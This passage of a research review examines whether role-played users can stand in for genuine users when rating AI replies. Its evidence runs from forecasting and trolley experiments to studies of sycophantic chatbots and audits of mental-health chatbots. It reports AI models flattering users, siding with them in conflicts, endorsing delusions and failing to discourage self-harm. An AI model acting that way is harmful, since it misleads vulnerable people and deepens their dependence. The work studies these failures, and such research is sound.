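People can also overestimate how upset they would be. *People overestimate their reactions to racism* (Yong, 2009) describes an experiment on this that Kerry Kawakami and colleagues published in *Science* in 2009. They recruited 120 volunteers, none of them black. Half sat in a room with a white actor and a black actor, whom they took for fellow volunteers. The black actor bumped the white actor's knee on the way out. The white actor said nothing, complained about black people in general, or used a racist slur. When the black actor came back, the volunteers rated their mood and picked one of the two as a partner for a word task. The other half only heard about the scene and predicted their reactions.

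People who predicted their reactions expected the remarks to upset them badly, but those in the room were no more distressed after a remark than after silence, and 63% of them chose the white actor. Yong puts the share of predictors who chose the white actor at about 10 to 20%, while the Yale Daily News gives 25% for people who read about the incident. A third group watched a film of the scene from the volunteer's seat, and only 17% chose the white actor, compared with 73% of the people who lived through it. The more vivid scenario did not improve the predictions, which is discouraging for developers who hope to fix role-play with longer scenario cards.

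The predictors may have wanted to look good. Yong doubts this, because the people in the room were under the same social pressure. But the people in the room thought the remark had nothing to do with the experiment, whereas the predictors knew the researchers were asking about racism. So some of the gap could come from how people present themselves rather than from failed imagination. Workers who play a user are in the predictors' position too, since they know a developer will look at their choices.

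The lead author's explanation, in York University's *Study finds reactions to racism not as strong as we think*, is that people do not think of themselves as prejudiced and so predict that they would be upset and act on it. In a later review, *Confronting intergroup bias*, Kawakami, Karmali and Vaccarino (2019) conclude that people often overestimate how much acts of prejudice will affect them. People can also underestimate the effect. In *The Emotional Impact of Ambivalent Sexism*, Bosson, Pinel and Vandello (2009) compared 188 students' forecasts with women's reports of real experiences. The students overestimated the harm of openly hostile sexism but underestimated the harm of benevolent sexism, which presents itself as protective or admiring.

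People may predict the emotion that a situation is supposed to cause. Harassment is supposed to cause anger and a racist remark outrage, while a patronizing compliment isn't supposed to cause much emotion. If people predict this way, the size and direction of the error in role-played users' ratings would depend on what people believe about each situation, so a developer couldn't correct the ratings by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

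### Calm people and distressed people

The economist George Loewenstein offers a more general explanation, the hot-cold empathy gap. People in a cold, or calm, state underestimate how much a hot state such as pain, craving or fear would change what they want. People in a hot state don't notice how much it is affecting them, and expect to go on wanting the same things. People also make both errors when they judge somebody else.

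An entry on the *Hot-cold empathy gap* at behavioraleconomics.com describes an experiment in which smokers predicted how much they would value smoking at a second session. Some were craving a cigarette when they made the prediction, and others were not. Those who weren't craving one predicted too low a value, even though they had presumably craved cigarettes many times before.

Hiring workers who have lived through the situation they role-play is only a partial remedy. A man whose mother died ten years ago knows things about grief that other workers don't, but he is calm when he makes his choices. *Changing Places* (Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2013) divides emotional perspective-taking into two judgments: how I would react in that situation, and how the other person differs from me. Recruiting workers who resemble the users should improve the second judgment. It does less for the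 first, because a calm person can misjudge how he himself would react.

Craving builds and fades within hours, so the findings on smokers are only a rough guide to grief, which lasts for months and includes many calm days. Loewenstein's account also gives no reason to treat a choice made in distress as the correct one. A grieving woman who picks a response at three in the morning may think it a poor choice by noon. A developer who wants to know what she prefers has to decide which judgment counts, and a role-played user may come closer to her noon judgment.

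### A real choice about mice

Emotion can also affect moral choices. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, built a live version of the trolley problem, the thought experiment about whether to divert a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of five. A student entered a laboratory with five mice in one cage and a single mouse in another. An experimenter explained that the five mice would get a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. In fact, no mouse received a shock.

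Of the 192 students who faced the cages, 16% did not press the button. Of 83 others who read a description of the same scene, 34% said they would not press it. The difference is 18 percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly 11 points. The students who faced the cages were on average 55% certain that no shock would come, but most found the choice very uncomfortable, and excluding the firmest sceptics didn't change the results. The paper cites FeldmanHall and colleagues (2012), who found people more willing to harm others for profit when the money was real than when it was hypothetical.

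The Bradley-Terry formula shows how such differences would affect a reward model. If 66% of people say they would press the button, pressing scores 0.7 points higher than not pressing. If 84% actually press it, the difference should be 1.7 points. The hypothetical answers put the two options in the right order but make the gap too small. With the racist remark, the order is wrong too, because the film viewers' predictions would put the white partner 1.6 points behind, while the choices of the people in the room would put him a point ahead.

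The study also tested whether hypothetical answers predict individual choices. The students' answers to ten imaginary dilemmas did not significantly predict whether they pressed the real button, although they did predict how much the students doubted their decision and how uncomfortable they felt. In the group that only read about the mice, answers to the same dilemmas did predict what people said they would do. Evans and Brandt (2019) objected that a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in the other do not show that the groups differ, and they found no significant difference when they tested for one. In their reply, *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?* (2019), Bostyn and Roets accepted the point and said the study was too small for that test.

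Later studies found that hypothetical answers have some predictive value. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (2025), Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues had 794 people choose whether two volunteers or a third would get a real electric shock. The abstract says answers to imaginary dilemmas predicted the real choices "moderately", though Bostyn, in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, calls the connection "only very modest". In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, Dickinson (2026) had 301 people decide which strangers would lose a $1 bonus. For some kinds of choice, their decisions matched those they had made in imaginary dilemmas four or five years earlier.

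In both of these later studies, the person choosing had nothing to lose, because the decision-maker's own dollar was safe and the shock went to someone else. The studies therefore suggest that imagined choices reveal something about a person's principles when only other people bear the consequences, but a genuine user who asks a chatbot for advice usually bears them herself.

### Paying with imaginary money

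Economists have found that people say they would pay more for something than they do pay when the seller takes the money, an error known as hypothetical bias. Economists generally distrust choices without consequences, and Dickinson describes real stakes as a basic requirement of a valid laboratory experiment.

In *What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?*, List and Gallet (2001) combined 29 studies and found that people overstated values about threefold on average in hypothetical settings. In *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005) found a median ratio of hypothetical to actual value of 1.35 across 83 comparisons from 28 studies. At that ratio, a person who offers £27 in a survey would pay £20. The mean was about 2.6 because a few comparisons had very large ratios. Threefold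 therefore exaggerates the usual error, and the ratios vary too widely for any single correction factor to be reliable.

Attempts to correct hypothetical bias have had mixed success. Cummings and Taylor (1999) read people a script that explained the bias before they answered, which brought hypothetical answers into line with real ones. When List (2001) tried a similar script at a sports card market, it worked on ordinary buyers but not on experienced dealers. Researchers have also tried counting a "yes" only if the person is very sure of it. Murphy and colleagues found some evidence that such corrections help. They also found less bias when people chose between options than when they named a price, which is encouraging for preference data, most of which consists of choices.

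This kind of exaggeration matters when one of two responses would harm the user more than the other. In an invented example, a woman has hidden her debts from her sister. Response A urges her to confess, which would do her 6 points of good and 4 points of harm through shame and quarrels. Response B suggests a repayment plan, which would do her 3 points of good and no harm. She prefers B, by 3 to 2. A worker who feels only half of the harm prefers A, by 4 to 3. If both responses did her the same amount of harm, the worker's mistake would cancel out.

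This suggests that role-played users will tend to favour advice that is admirable and hard to follow, such as confessing, confronting him, or seeing a doctor tonight. Such advice may still be right. People in debt may well be better off if they confess, and the worker may see that more clearly than they do. But then the worker's choice is an opinion about what would be good for the woman and doesn't show what she prefers.

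### The old dispute over role-play

From the 1960s onwards, social psychologists argued about whether role-play could replace deception in experiments. Many of their experiments deceived participants. In the best known, Stanley Milgram ordered participants to give another man what they believed were painful shocks. Woodzicka and LaFrance recall that people asked to forecast the result thought most participants would refuse, but most obeyed. In *Human Use of Human Subjects*, Herbert Kelman (1967) objected to routine deception and proposed that researchers try role-play instead, with participants who know the situation is invented and act as if it were real.

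Jonathan Freedman (1969), in *Role Playing*, objected that role-playing would only collect people's guesses about how they would behave. Don Mixon (1972), in *Instead of Deception*, answered that acting out a scene is different from being asked about it. He had people act out Milgram's experiment and found that anywhere from none to all of them could obey, depending on how clearly the scene showed that the victim was in danger. Joel Cooper (1976), in *Deception and Role Playing*, still defended deception for questions that role-play couldn't settle.

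The usual summary of the experiments comparing the two methods is that role-players often reproduced main effects but were less reliable for interactions and involuntary reactions. A main effect is a difference that holds on average, such as people preferring responses with condolences. An interaction is a difference that depends on something else, such as condolences pleasing people who announce a death but irritating people who ask about a contract. This weakness would be serious for an emotional support system, which needs to learn many such interactions.

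That summary rests on a fairly small number of old experiments, and the forecasting studies suggest it overrates role-play in emotionally charged situations. Kawakami's predictors got a main effect wrong. They expected a racist remark to make them less likely to choose the white partner, but the people in the room were, if anything, more likely to choose him after one. The evidence on involuntary reactions fits the summary better. When Woodzicka and LaFrance coded the interviewees' faces, they found that women who got the harassing questions held polite, joyless smiles for longer than the others, about 6.4 seconds in total compared with 4.8. The difference only just reached significance, but a questionnaire about an imaginary interview probably couldn't have found it.

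Mixon's distinction between imagining a scene and acting it out also counts in favour of data from workers who play a user. The women who imagined the interview and the volunteers who heard about the knee were answering questions about a scene, whereas a worker in a live chat acts it out and reads the system's actual response. The actress in the Norwegian study who reported relief from a fear of cancer she didn't have was doing more than guessing. The forecasting experiments may therefore exaggerate the judgment gap for workers who play a part with some commitment, and describe it more accurately for those who glance at a stranger's message and pick a response.

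Researchers still disagree about using deception. In *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, Colman, Gold and Pulford criticized the mouse experiment for deceiving participants, partly because deception may make people distrust later studies. Bostyn and Roets replied that some questions, especially about reactions to harm or danger, cannot be studied without deception. AI developers can sometimes avoid this dilemma, because people with real needs already use their products and some would agree to rate the responses.

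### Answers with no stable preference behind them

All of this assumes that the worker has a preference, even if it may be the wrong one. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that sometimes there is no preference at all. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the method used to train InstructGPT.) The paper draws on the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave nearly random answers when a survey repeated a political question. People with no opinion answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

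Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same pattern in two datasets. In PRISM, they found 683 cases in which one person had rated two nearly identical exchanges. The scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in about 20% of these cases. One participant gave the same reply to "Hello" a 10, a 50 and a 100. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, one annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to the same request in different words.

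Some of this instability may have ordinary causes. PRISM participants saw up to four responses side by side, so a plain greeting could deserve a high score next to three bad responses and a low score next to three good ones. People can also have a reason to change their choice. In the study with real shocks, about a third of participants switched when they faced the dilemma again, mostly to share the pain out fairly. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of 44 ratings of identical exchanges as "non-attitudes", answers with no preference behind them, but they had selected those 44 for being inconsistent, so the result can't be used to estimate how common non-attitudes are among all ratings.

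In the PluriHarms safety data, the more inconsistent annotators rated prompts as less harmful, by about 13 points on average. Removing the highly inconsistent ones flipped the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. This is a problem for anyone who relies on averaging, which cancels out noise only when it pushes ratings up as often as down. But the flipped labels are not necessarily better. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 will look consistent because their ratings have little room to vary, and that alone could make the consistent annotators seem stricter. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model.

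"Genuine preference" here means an attitude that stays the same over time and under different wording. It does not mean the preference of a genuine user. A worker who always likes condolences, however the message is phrased, has a genuine preference in this sense but may still choose differently from every bereaved person who uses the system. A woman who wants comfort at night and practical help in the morning would fail a consistency test, although her need is real both times. PRISM's participants wrote as themselves, so role-play can't have caused the instability in their preferences.

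### Where to expect a judgment gap

These mechanisms imply that the gap between role-players' and genuine users' judgments should be small on tasks where a calm person with nothing at stake has everything needed to judge, and large where the user's state or situation would change the choice.

| What the two responses differ in | What the enacted user lacks | Predicted gap |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a date or a line of code is correct | Nothing that matters | Small |
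| Length, layout or grammar of a routine email | Little, apart from personal taste | Small |
| Whether to confront a harasser or stay safe | Fear, and a job to lose | Large, with enacted users keener on confrontation |
| Whether to admit a debt or an illness to someone | Shame, and the cost of the quarrel | Large, with enacted users keener on admitting it |
| Whether a partner or parent behaved badly | Loyalty, and a shared history | Large, in an uncertain direction |
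| How to comfort someone in acute grief | The distress itself | Large, in an uncertain direction |

The rows on fear and cost are based on experiments. The rows on shame and loyalty are extrapolations, because nobody in these studies had a secret to keep or a partner to defend. A loyal user might resent criticism of her partner, or be grateful that someone finally said it. Experiments with flattering chatbots, some hypothetical and some live, are relevant to part of the loyalty row. The small gaps also need testing, because a worker who doesn't need the code may not notice that it fails on the user's own files.

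A single message can belong in two rows, depending on how the responses to it differ. If two responses to the woman with the phone contract differ only in how clearly they explain the cancellation, workers and bereaved users should mostly agree on which is better. If one mentions the voicemail before the £18 a month and the other mentions it after, a worker may see only a difference in layout, even though the woman could lose the recording.

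## Feedback on emotional support

Studies of AI support resemble preference data more than most experiments on imagined situations do, because participants rate replies from an AI system. One set of experiments includes both people who imagined a problem and people who had one.

### An imagined quarrel and a real one

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter users more than it should. They first showed that sycophancy is common, using 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but eleven AI models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

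In the first of three experiments on users, 804 people each read one of four conflicts from that forum and imagined being the person who had posted it. They then read an AI reply that either took the poster's side or agreed with the community that the poster was wrong. The second experiment used the same conflicts with 801 people, but the researchers told half of them that a human had written the reply. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an AI over eight rounds of live chat. The researchers had instructed the AI to treat the participant's actions as either justified or unjustified.

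Participants used seven-point scales to rate how right they had been, how willing they were to repair the relationship (for example, by apologizing), and how good the reply was. The table shows how ratings after an agreeing reply differed from those after a critical one.

| Effect of agreement, in points | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Own conflict |
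|---|---|---|---|
| Sense of being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |

Every effect had the same direction in imagined and real conflicts, but the sizes differed. A developer who had tested only imagined conflicts would have overestimated the influence of sycophancy on users' views and intentions, by half in the mildest case and almost threefold in the worst. The preference for agreeing replies differed less between imagined and real conflicts. The difference between 0.64 and 0.46 could easily be due to chance, although 0.90 is probably a real exaggeration. Participants rated agreeing replies more highly in both kinds of conflict, which is the result that matters most for preference data. But each participant rated only one kind of reply, so nobody chose between an agreeing reply and the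 alternative.

Cheng and colleagues also give the differences as percentages, so the approximate averages can be worked out. After an agreeing reply, all three groups felt about equally right, at 5.1 to 5.3 points. After a critical one, the two groups that had imagined the conflict fell to 3.3 and 3.6, while people with a conflict of their own stayed at about 4.2. Willingness to repair was around 5 points in all three groups after criticism, but after agreement it fell to 3.7 and 3.9 in the groups that had imagined the conflict and only to about 4.4 among people with a real one.

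So people with a real conflict kept their own view when the AI criticized them, and still wanted to make up when it took their side. The AI swayed people who imagined the conflict in both cases. That makes sense, because they had only read a few paragraphs about the quarrel and had no relationship to lose. The simulated pain patients also gave in too easily.

Other differences between the experiments could explain part of this. An earlier version of the paper, released under the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), describes the methods in detail. In the imagined conflicts, the community had found the poster at fault, so criticism may have been more convincing. Participants' own conflicts had no outside verdict, and the researchers had steered participants towards ambiguous, fairly minor disputes. They also screened out 881 of 1,713 recruits for the live chat, mainly people who had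 never been in a situation very similar to one of four examples. The survey with an imagined conflict took 12 minutes and involved reading one reply, while the live chat took 20 minutes and let participants argue back. The sycophantic replies to imagined conflicts were GPT-4o's own, whereas the live chat used a version of GPT-4o instructed to agree.

The second experiment gives reason for caution about this comparison. It used the same conflicts as the first, but its effect on the sense of being right was half a point smaller, and the effect in the live chat was smaller by another half point. A difference of that size can therefore arise even when all the participants are imagining the situation. The people in the live chat were not quite genuine users either, since they were paid to discuss an old conflict for a survey.

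### Reading someone else's feelings

Three kinds of people can judge a supportive reply: the person in distress, a bystander such as a paid annotator, and a clinician. Someone role-playing a user is a bystander who tries to imagine being the person in distress, and so has to work out what that person feels.

*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people identify the emotions in someone else's social media posts. In the study, 123 people submitted 729 of their own posts and marked which of 28 emotion categories each one expressed. Six other people then labelled each post. Three shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and three differed on at least two of these.

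The researchers scored the annotators with F1, which combines the share of the author's emotions they identified with the share of their labels that were correct. A perfect score is 1. Averaged over the emotions, similar annotators scored 0.32 and dissimilar ones 0.28. Similar annotators identified 29% of the emotions that authors had marked, and 38% of these annotators' labels were correct. The combined votes of five language models scored 0.40, mostly because the models identified more of the emotions. Recruiting annotators who resemble the users seems to help, but only a little.

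Outsiders recognized emotions well when the author had named the feeling, as in posts that contained "happy" or "thank you", but badly when the wording didn't indicate it. One author introduced a pet dove called Toki in a single cheerful line and marked it as love, excitement and optimism. Other posts came from the middle of a discussion that the annotators could not see. Relief was among the hardest emotions to recognize, while similar annotators recognized grief comparatively well.

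These scores probably exaggerate how badly annotators would misread a message to a chatbot. With 28 categories, an annotator who marks joy where the author marked excitement gets no credit, and Li and colleagues suspected that some authors had labelled their own posts carelessly. The pattern of errors is more informative than the scores because it shows that outsiders depend on explicit words, and the bereaved woman's message about the phone contract contains no word for a feeling.

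A reply can also disappoint for reasons that appear nowhere in the conversation. For *SENSE-7* (2025), Suh, Le and colleagues had 109 office workers rate the empathy of each AI reply in 695 of their own conversations. Their standards were highly individual, and a single poor reply substantially lowered the rating of the whole conversation. In explaining their ratings, they mentioned expectations they had never typed. A language model given the conversations predicted the correct rating, out of five levels, 49% of the time. The study did not test human bystanders in the same way, but a bystander who reads only the transcript lacks the same information.

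### Experts see different things

Trained experts do not necessarily agree with the person in distress about the quality of a reply more than ordinary annotators do. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had three communication experts and a group of crowdworkers rate 200 text conversations. In one of the study's four datasets, the people who had shared a problem also rated the reply they received, on six qualities such as feeling understood, validated and cared for. Crowdworkers agreed with those people at a median kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.33. The experts agreed with them at only 0.11, although the experts, like the actors in Rochester, were fairly consistent with one another.

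The experts may have agreed less with help-seekers partly because they were stricter. The version of kappa in this study falls when one group gives lower marks throughout, even if both groups rank the replies the same way, and the experts were stricter than the crowdworkers on 18 of 21 qualities. Kumar and colleagues suggest that help-seekers and crowdworkers may both have inflated their marks out of politeness, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are. Even so, the crowdworkers' kappa was only 0.33, so they were a poor substitute for help-seekers too.

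The experts agreed most on visible behaviour, such as whether the supporter gave practical advice or asked the person to say more, and less on whether the supporter had shown understanding. Crowdworkers were less reliable at recognising dismissive replies. In 48% of the conversations that experts found dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought the reply validated the person's emotions or showed understanding. One such reply included the remark "we all wish things were different".

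Agreement with the user is harder to notice than a brush-off, because it can sound kind. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan et al., 2026) distinguishes three things a supportive reply can do: soothe, reframe (offer another way of seeing the situation), or endorse (agree with the user about what caused the problem or who is to blame). In the study, GPT-5.6 replied to about 3,000 Reddit posts in its default style, as a close friend, and as a licensed therapist. Both personas soothed more than the default, but the friend endorsed more and reframed less, while the therapist did the opposite.

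Ninety-four members of the public judged the three replies to 30 of the posts, and two annotators from a university counselling programme coded 60 of those 90 replies. Both annotators agreed that endorsement was present in 30 instances, and a majority of lay raters noticed it in 18 of them (60%, confidence interval 42% to 75%). The rate was 86% for soothing and 67% for reframing. The lay raters found the friend's and the therapist's replies almost equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4. People who chose between these replies on helpfulness alone would therefore give a developer almost no information about how much the system endorses.

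The clinically trained annotators are an imperfect standard, however. The kappa between them was 0.80 for soothing but only 0.40 for endorsement. The average lay rating of endorsement agreed with the average expert rating about as well, at 0.41. Averaging raises agreement, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that endorsement is hard for both experts and lay raters to judge. Chi and colleagues also point out that endorsement can be right, for instance when somebody has treated the user badly.

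Their lay raters judged other people's posts, so the results don't show whether the person in distress would notice endorsement, and there is reason to doubt it. Cheng and colleagues report that participants in the experiments on sycophancy described the AI as objective or fair about as often when it flattered them as when it didn't. This may explain an apparent conflict with *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), in which Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues surveyed 202 adults who had recent mental health concerns and had used AI for emotional support. Overall, respondents ranked honesty above warmth. People can want honesty and still reward agreement if they take a machine's agreement as an honest assessment. The survey also asked what people value in general, not which of two replies they would pick when distressed.

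### Choosing whom to talk to

Genuine users have usually chosen to take a problem to a chatbot, while paid workers talk to one because the task requires it. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, found that this difference can affect ratings. In two experiments, participants recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. About two thirds chose the AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant an AI or human partner, told them which it was, and let them chat for five minutes. The analysis covers 944 people who shared an experience.

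Among people who had asked for an AI, those who got one rated its empathy 0.72 points higher than those who got a human stranger rated theirs. People who had asked for a human but got the AI were somewhat more satisfied than people who talked to a human, but they did not find the AI more empathic. When a language model coded the AI's replies for empathy, there was no difference between replies to people who had asked for an AI and replies to people who had not.

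Shi and colleagues randomized which partner people got but not which one they chose, so choosing may have had no effect in itself. People who asked for the AI already thought it much less judgmental than a human, and they might have rated it highly however they came to use it. In either case, ratings from people assigned to a chatbot for a task may understate how supportive it seems to those who seek it out. The study did not test whether this would also change which of two replies from the same chatbot people prefer. That is less clear, since a general liking for AI should raise their ratings of both.

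Who people think wrote a reply can also change how they rate it. In the second sycophancy experiment, participants rated the quality of the same replies about 0.64 points higher when they thought a human had written them. But the replies influenced them just as much either way, so Cheng and colleagues warn that labelling a reply as AI-generated does not protect people from flattery.

### Three replies to a grieving woman

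Suppose the bereaved woman writes again. This message and the three replies are constructed.

> mums flat has to be empty by the 30th and i havent been in since the funeral. my sister came to the hospital twice in two months and now shes "too busy". she never cared about mum

- **Reply A:** I'm so sorry. You've carried all of this alone, and you're right, your sister never cared the way you did. You deserve so much better.
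- **Reply B:** Your mum wouldn't want you to be sad! Put some music on, start with one drawer, and soon you'll see how strong this has made you.
- **Reply C:** That's a horrible deadline to have. Could you ask for two more weeks, and for a friend to come with you? I can't tell from here why your sister is staying away. Was she like this before your mum got ill?

A role-played user can tell that all three replies are easy to follow, A is warm, B is breezy, and C is the most practical. Most would probably also see that B's cheerfulness is a problem. Almajed and ALdayel (2025), in *Incongruent Positivity*, call such cheerfulness dismissive, minimizing or unrealistic, and had pairs of trained annotators look for it in replies to Reddit posts. The annotators agreed very well on milder problems, with a kappa of 0.88, but less well on grief and stress. They also judged which of two replies would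 give more emotional relief. The study did not ask the people who had written the posts, although relief is one of the feelings that outsiders judge least accurately.

A role-played user might well choose A over C for its warmth. A clinician is more likely to object that two sentences are too little evidence for A to confirm an accusation. The woman might like A too. If she responds like the people in the live chat, she will also become more certain that she is right and slightly less willing to call her sister, but her rating wouldn't show either change.

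But the clinician doesn't know the sister. If she has neglected their mother for twenty years, A is the only reply that acknowledges it, and C's question sounds like yet another defence of the sister. C also suggests asking a friend for help. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, the most common reason for turning to AI was not wanting to burden other people, so the woman may have written to a chatbot to avoid asking a friend. Even B could be the best reply if "start with one drawer" is what her mother used to say. Only the woman can tell whether a reply makes her feel understood.

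### What to ask each judge

The best evidence for letting role-players rate tone comes from Kumar and colleagues. Of the 21 qualities in their study, crowdworkers agreed with experts as well as experts usually agreed with each other on only one, which was whether a reply expressed warmth or concern. The case for letting role-players rate clarity rests more on common sense, because a reader doesn't have to be bereaved to notice that a sentence is confusing. The experts agreed poorly on how easy replies were to understand, possibly because nearly all the replies were easy to understand.

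Only the person who receives a reply can feel understood or relieved by it. A role-player can report relief, as the actress in the Norwegian study did, but that relief is part of the performance. A worker who has never dreaded opening the door of that flat can only guess whether a reply makes it easier to open. Relief also takes time to show. The woman's rating right after reading the reply records whether it comforted her then, but a developer who wants to know whether she slept has to ask her the next day.

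A rating of a single reply cannot capture later dependence, whether the rater is a genuine user or playing a role. In a study with OpenAI, Shi and colleagues had 981 people talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. Participants were asked whether they would choose AI, a human or both for discussing personal issues. Among those assigned to personal topics, the share who would choose AI rose from 31.6% to 43.2%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.6% to 72.3%. Neither share changed much among those assigned to impersonal topics. The researchers did not record whom people actually turned to, so these stated preferences are not direct evidence of dependence. Participants whose conversations contained more validation of their feelings were more likely to choose AI at the end. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a quality people like in a reply could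 also draw them away from other people over a month.

| Quality of the reply | Enacted user | Person in distress | Clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and easy to follow | Can judge | Can judge | Can judge |
| Warm in tone | Can judge | Can judge | Can judge |
| Brushes the feeling aside | Catches obvious cases | Knows whether it felt that way | Better at spotting it in the text |
| Endorses a doubtful accusation | Often misses it | Knows the facts, but may welcome the agreement | Probably the best judge, though experts often disagree |
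| Makes the person feel understood | Can only guess | The only direct judge | Can only guess |
| Brings relief | Can only guess | Can judge, partly in hindsight | Can only guess |
| Leads to dependence | Cannot judge | Can report changes over weeks | Can warn of the risk, but needs to follow the person |

Most preference data don't separate these qualities. The worker picks A or C, and the data include only that choice. If the worker picked A for its tone, the reward model is still trained on A as the better reply in every respect, including the accusation against the sister. Asking about tone separately would at least separate a judgment the worker can make from the ones they can't.

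## Crisis disclosures, medical advice and harmful requests

People in danger sometimes prefer a dangerous reply. For example, a teenager who is hiding self-harm may well like a chatbot that offers to help keep it secret. Developers therefore judge such replies mainly by what clinicians or safety staff consider safe, and they give the user's preference less weight than they would if the user wanted comfort after a death. This strengthens the case for role-played users, because the people playing them don't need to feel what a real user would feel. But someone still has to write the messages, and a safety test is informative only if they resemble what people in danger write.

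### Written prompts and real conversations

Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, tested Ash, a chatbot for mental health support. They ran four published safety tests, which use prompts written by researchers, on Ash and on general-purpose models. They also searched 20,000 conversations between Ash and real users for suicidal thoughts and self-injury, and checked whether those users had received crisis resources such as a hotline number. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, the company that makes Ash, and a fifth has had research funding from it.

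Two of the four published tests were too easy to be useful because nearly every model passed them. Another used 30 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, each sent 100 times. Ash gave harmful answers 6.2% of the time, compared with 17% to 52% for the six general-purpose models.

For the audit of real conversations, a language model read each conversation four times and flagged 800. Ash's safety classifier, a separate program that shows users a banner with crisis resources, had already caught 456 of these. Clinicians read the rest and confirmed suicidal thoughts or self-injury in 80. Ash itself gave crisis resources in 77 of the 80. In the other three, users mentioned self-injury and received no crisis resources.

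Stamatis and colleagues report this as a failure rate of 0.38%, or 3 in 800. But the 800 include 264 conversations in which clinicians found no suicidal thoughts or self-injury. Without those, and assuming the classifier was right every time, the rate is 3 in 536, or about 0.6%.

The conversations the language model never flagged are a bigger worry. To check for missed cases, clinicians read a random sample of 600 without knowing how the software had labelled them. Six contained suicidal thoughts or self-injury, and all six users had received crisis resources. Stamatis and colleagues conclude that failures affect at most 0.5% of all conversations. However, only about 1% of conversations contained such risk, so half of the users at risk could go without help and the failure rate would still be within that limit. Six successes out of six are compatible with a failure rate as high as 46% among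 users at risk.

The study doesn't measure the gap between artificial tests and genuine use, because its two halves differ in more than the type of user. The published tests used Ash's language model alone and counted harmful content, while the audit covered the whole product, including the classifier and its banner, and counted missing crisis resources. The audit also included no other chatbot. Measuring the gap would have required applying one criterion to one product, once with enacted users and once with genuine ones.

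The audit is more useful for showing how people write. One user had agreed on a code with Ash in which shapes stood for things like self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and colours for how close the user was to acting. Later messages contained only the code. The classifier did not flag them, but Ash's language model recognized their meaning and gave crisis resources. A worker with a scenario card would be unlikely to invent such a code, which made sense only because of an earlier exchange.

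In one of the three conversations that the audit counted as failures, Ash calmed a user who wanted to self-harm but did not mention a hotline. The user left positive feedback, saying that after talking "I felt much better and the urge went away". Both judgments are reasonable, since the user had received crisis resources a week earlier and got them again three days later. Someone playing this user could have noticed the missing hotline but could not have reported that a real urge had passed.

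Users in the audit had agreed to share their data for research, and they may differ from those who refused. People who fear that a disclosure will reach their parents or employer seem less likely to agree, and more likely to hint at a problem instead of stating it.

### Replayed transcripts and simulated teenagers

Developers can also reuse genuine users' words to test other models. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) uses 589 stretches of conversation, averaging about 19 messages, from the transcripts of 18 people who reported delusions or other psychological harm linked to their use of chatbots. Each tested model was given the conversation up to one of the user's messages and wrote the next reply. A language model then checked the replies for 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or discouraging self-harm.

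All the models showed some of the harmful behaviours, although less often than the chatbots in the original transcripts. GPT-5.4's replies showed the delusion-related behaviours 15.6% of the time, compared with 86.2% in the originals. That comparison overstates the newer model's improvement, because Moore and colleagues had selected stretches in which the original chatbot misbehaved. Even GPT-4o, which wrote most of the original replies, showed these behaviours only 50.3% of the time when the researchers ran it again. They suggest that the replay also lacked features of the original product, such as memory of other conversations.

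Longer histories made some behaviours worse. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%, though the extra messages had no clear effect on sycophancy. Enacted users would have trouble reproducing this increase, since a worker who opens a new chat doesn't have months of history with the system. Short enacted conversations may therefore make a chatbot look safer than it is for the people who use it most.

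A replayed user cannot react to the tested model's reply. If the model gently questions a delusion, the user's next message in the transcript was still written in response to the original chatbot, which had agreed with the delusion. Replay shows how a model responds at a given moment, but not whether its response would have changed the conversation. The transcripts also come from 18 people who were harmed, who are not a representative sample of users.

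In *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a language model played the users instead, so they could react. Twelve clinicians wrote and reviewed 106 cases about teenagers aged 13 to 17, each with an opening message and facts that the teenager might reveal later. At certain points, the researchers copied the conversation and continued each copy with a different reaction. For example, the teenager might accept the suggestion to tell a parent in one copy and refuse it in the other. The tuberculosis research in India used the same logic with standardized patients.

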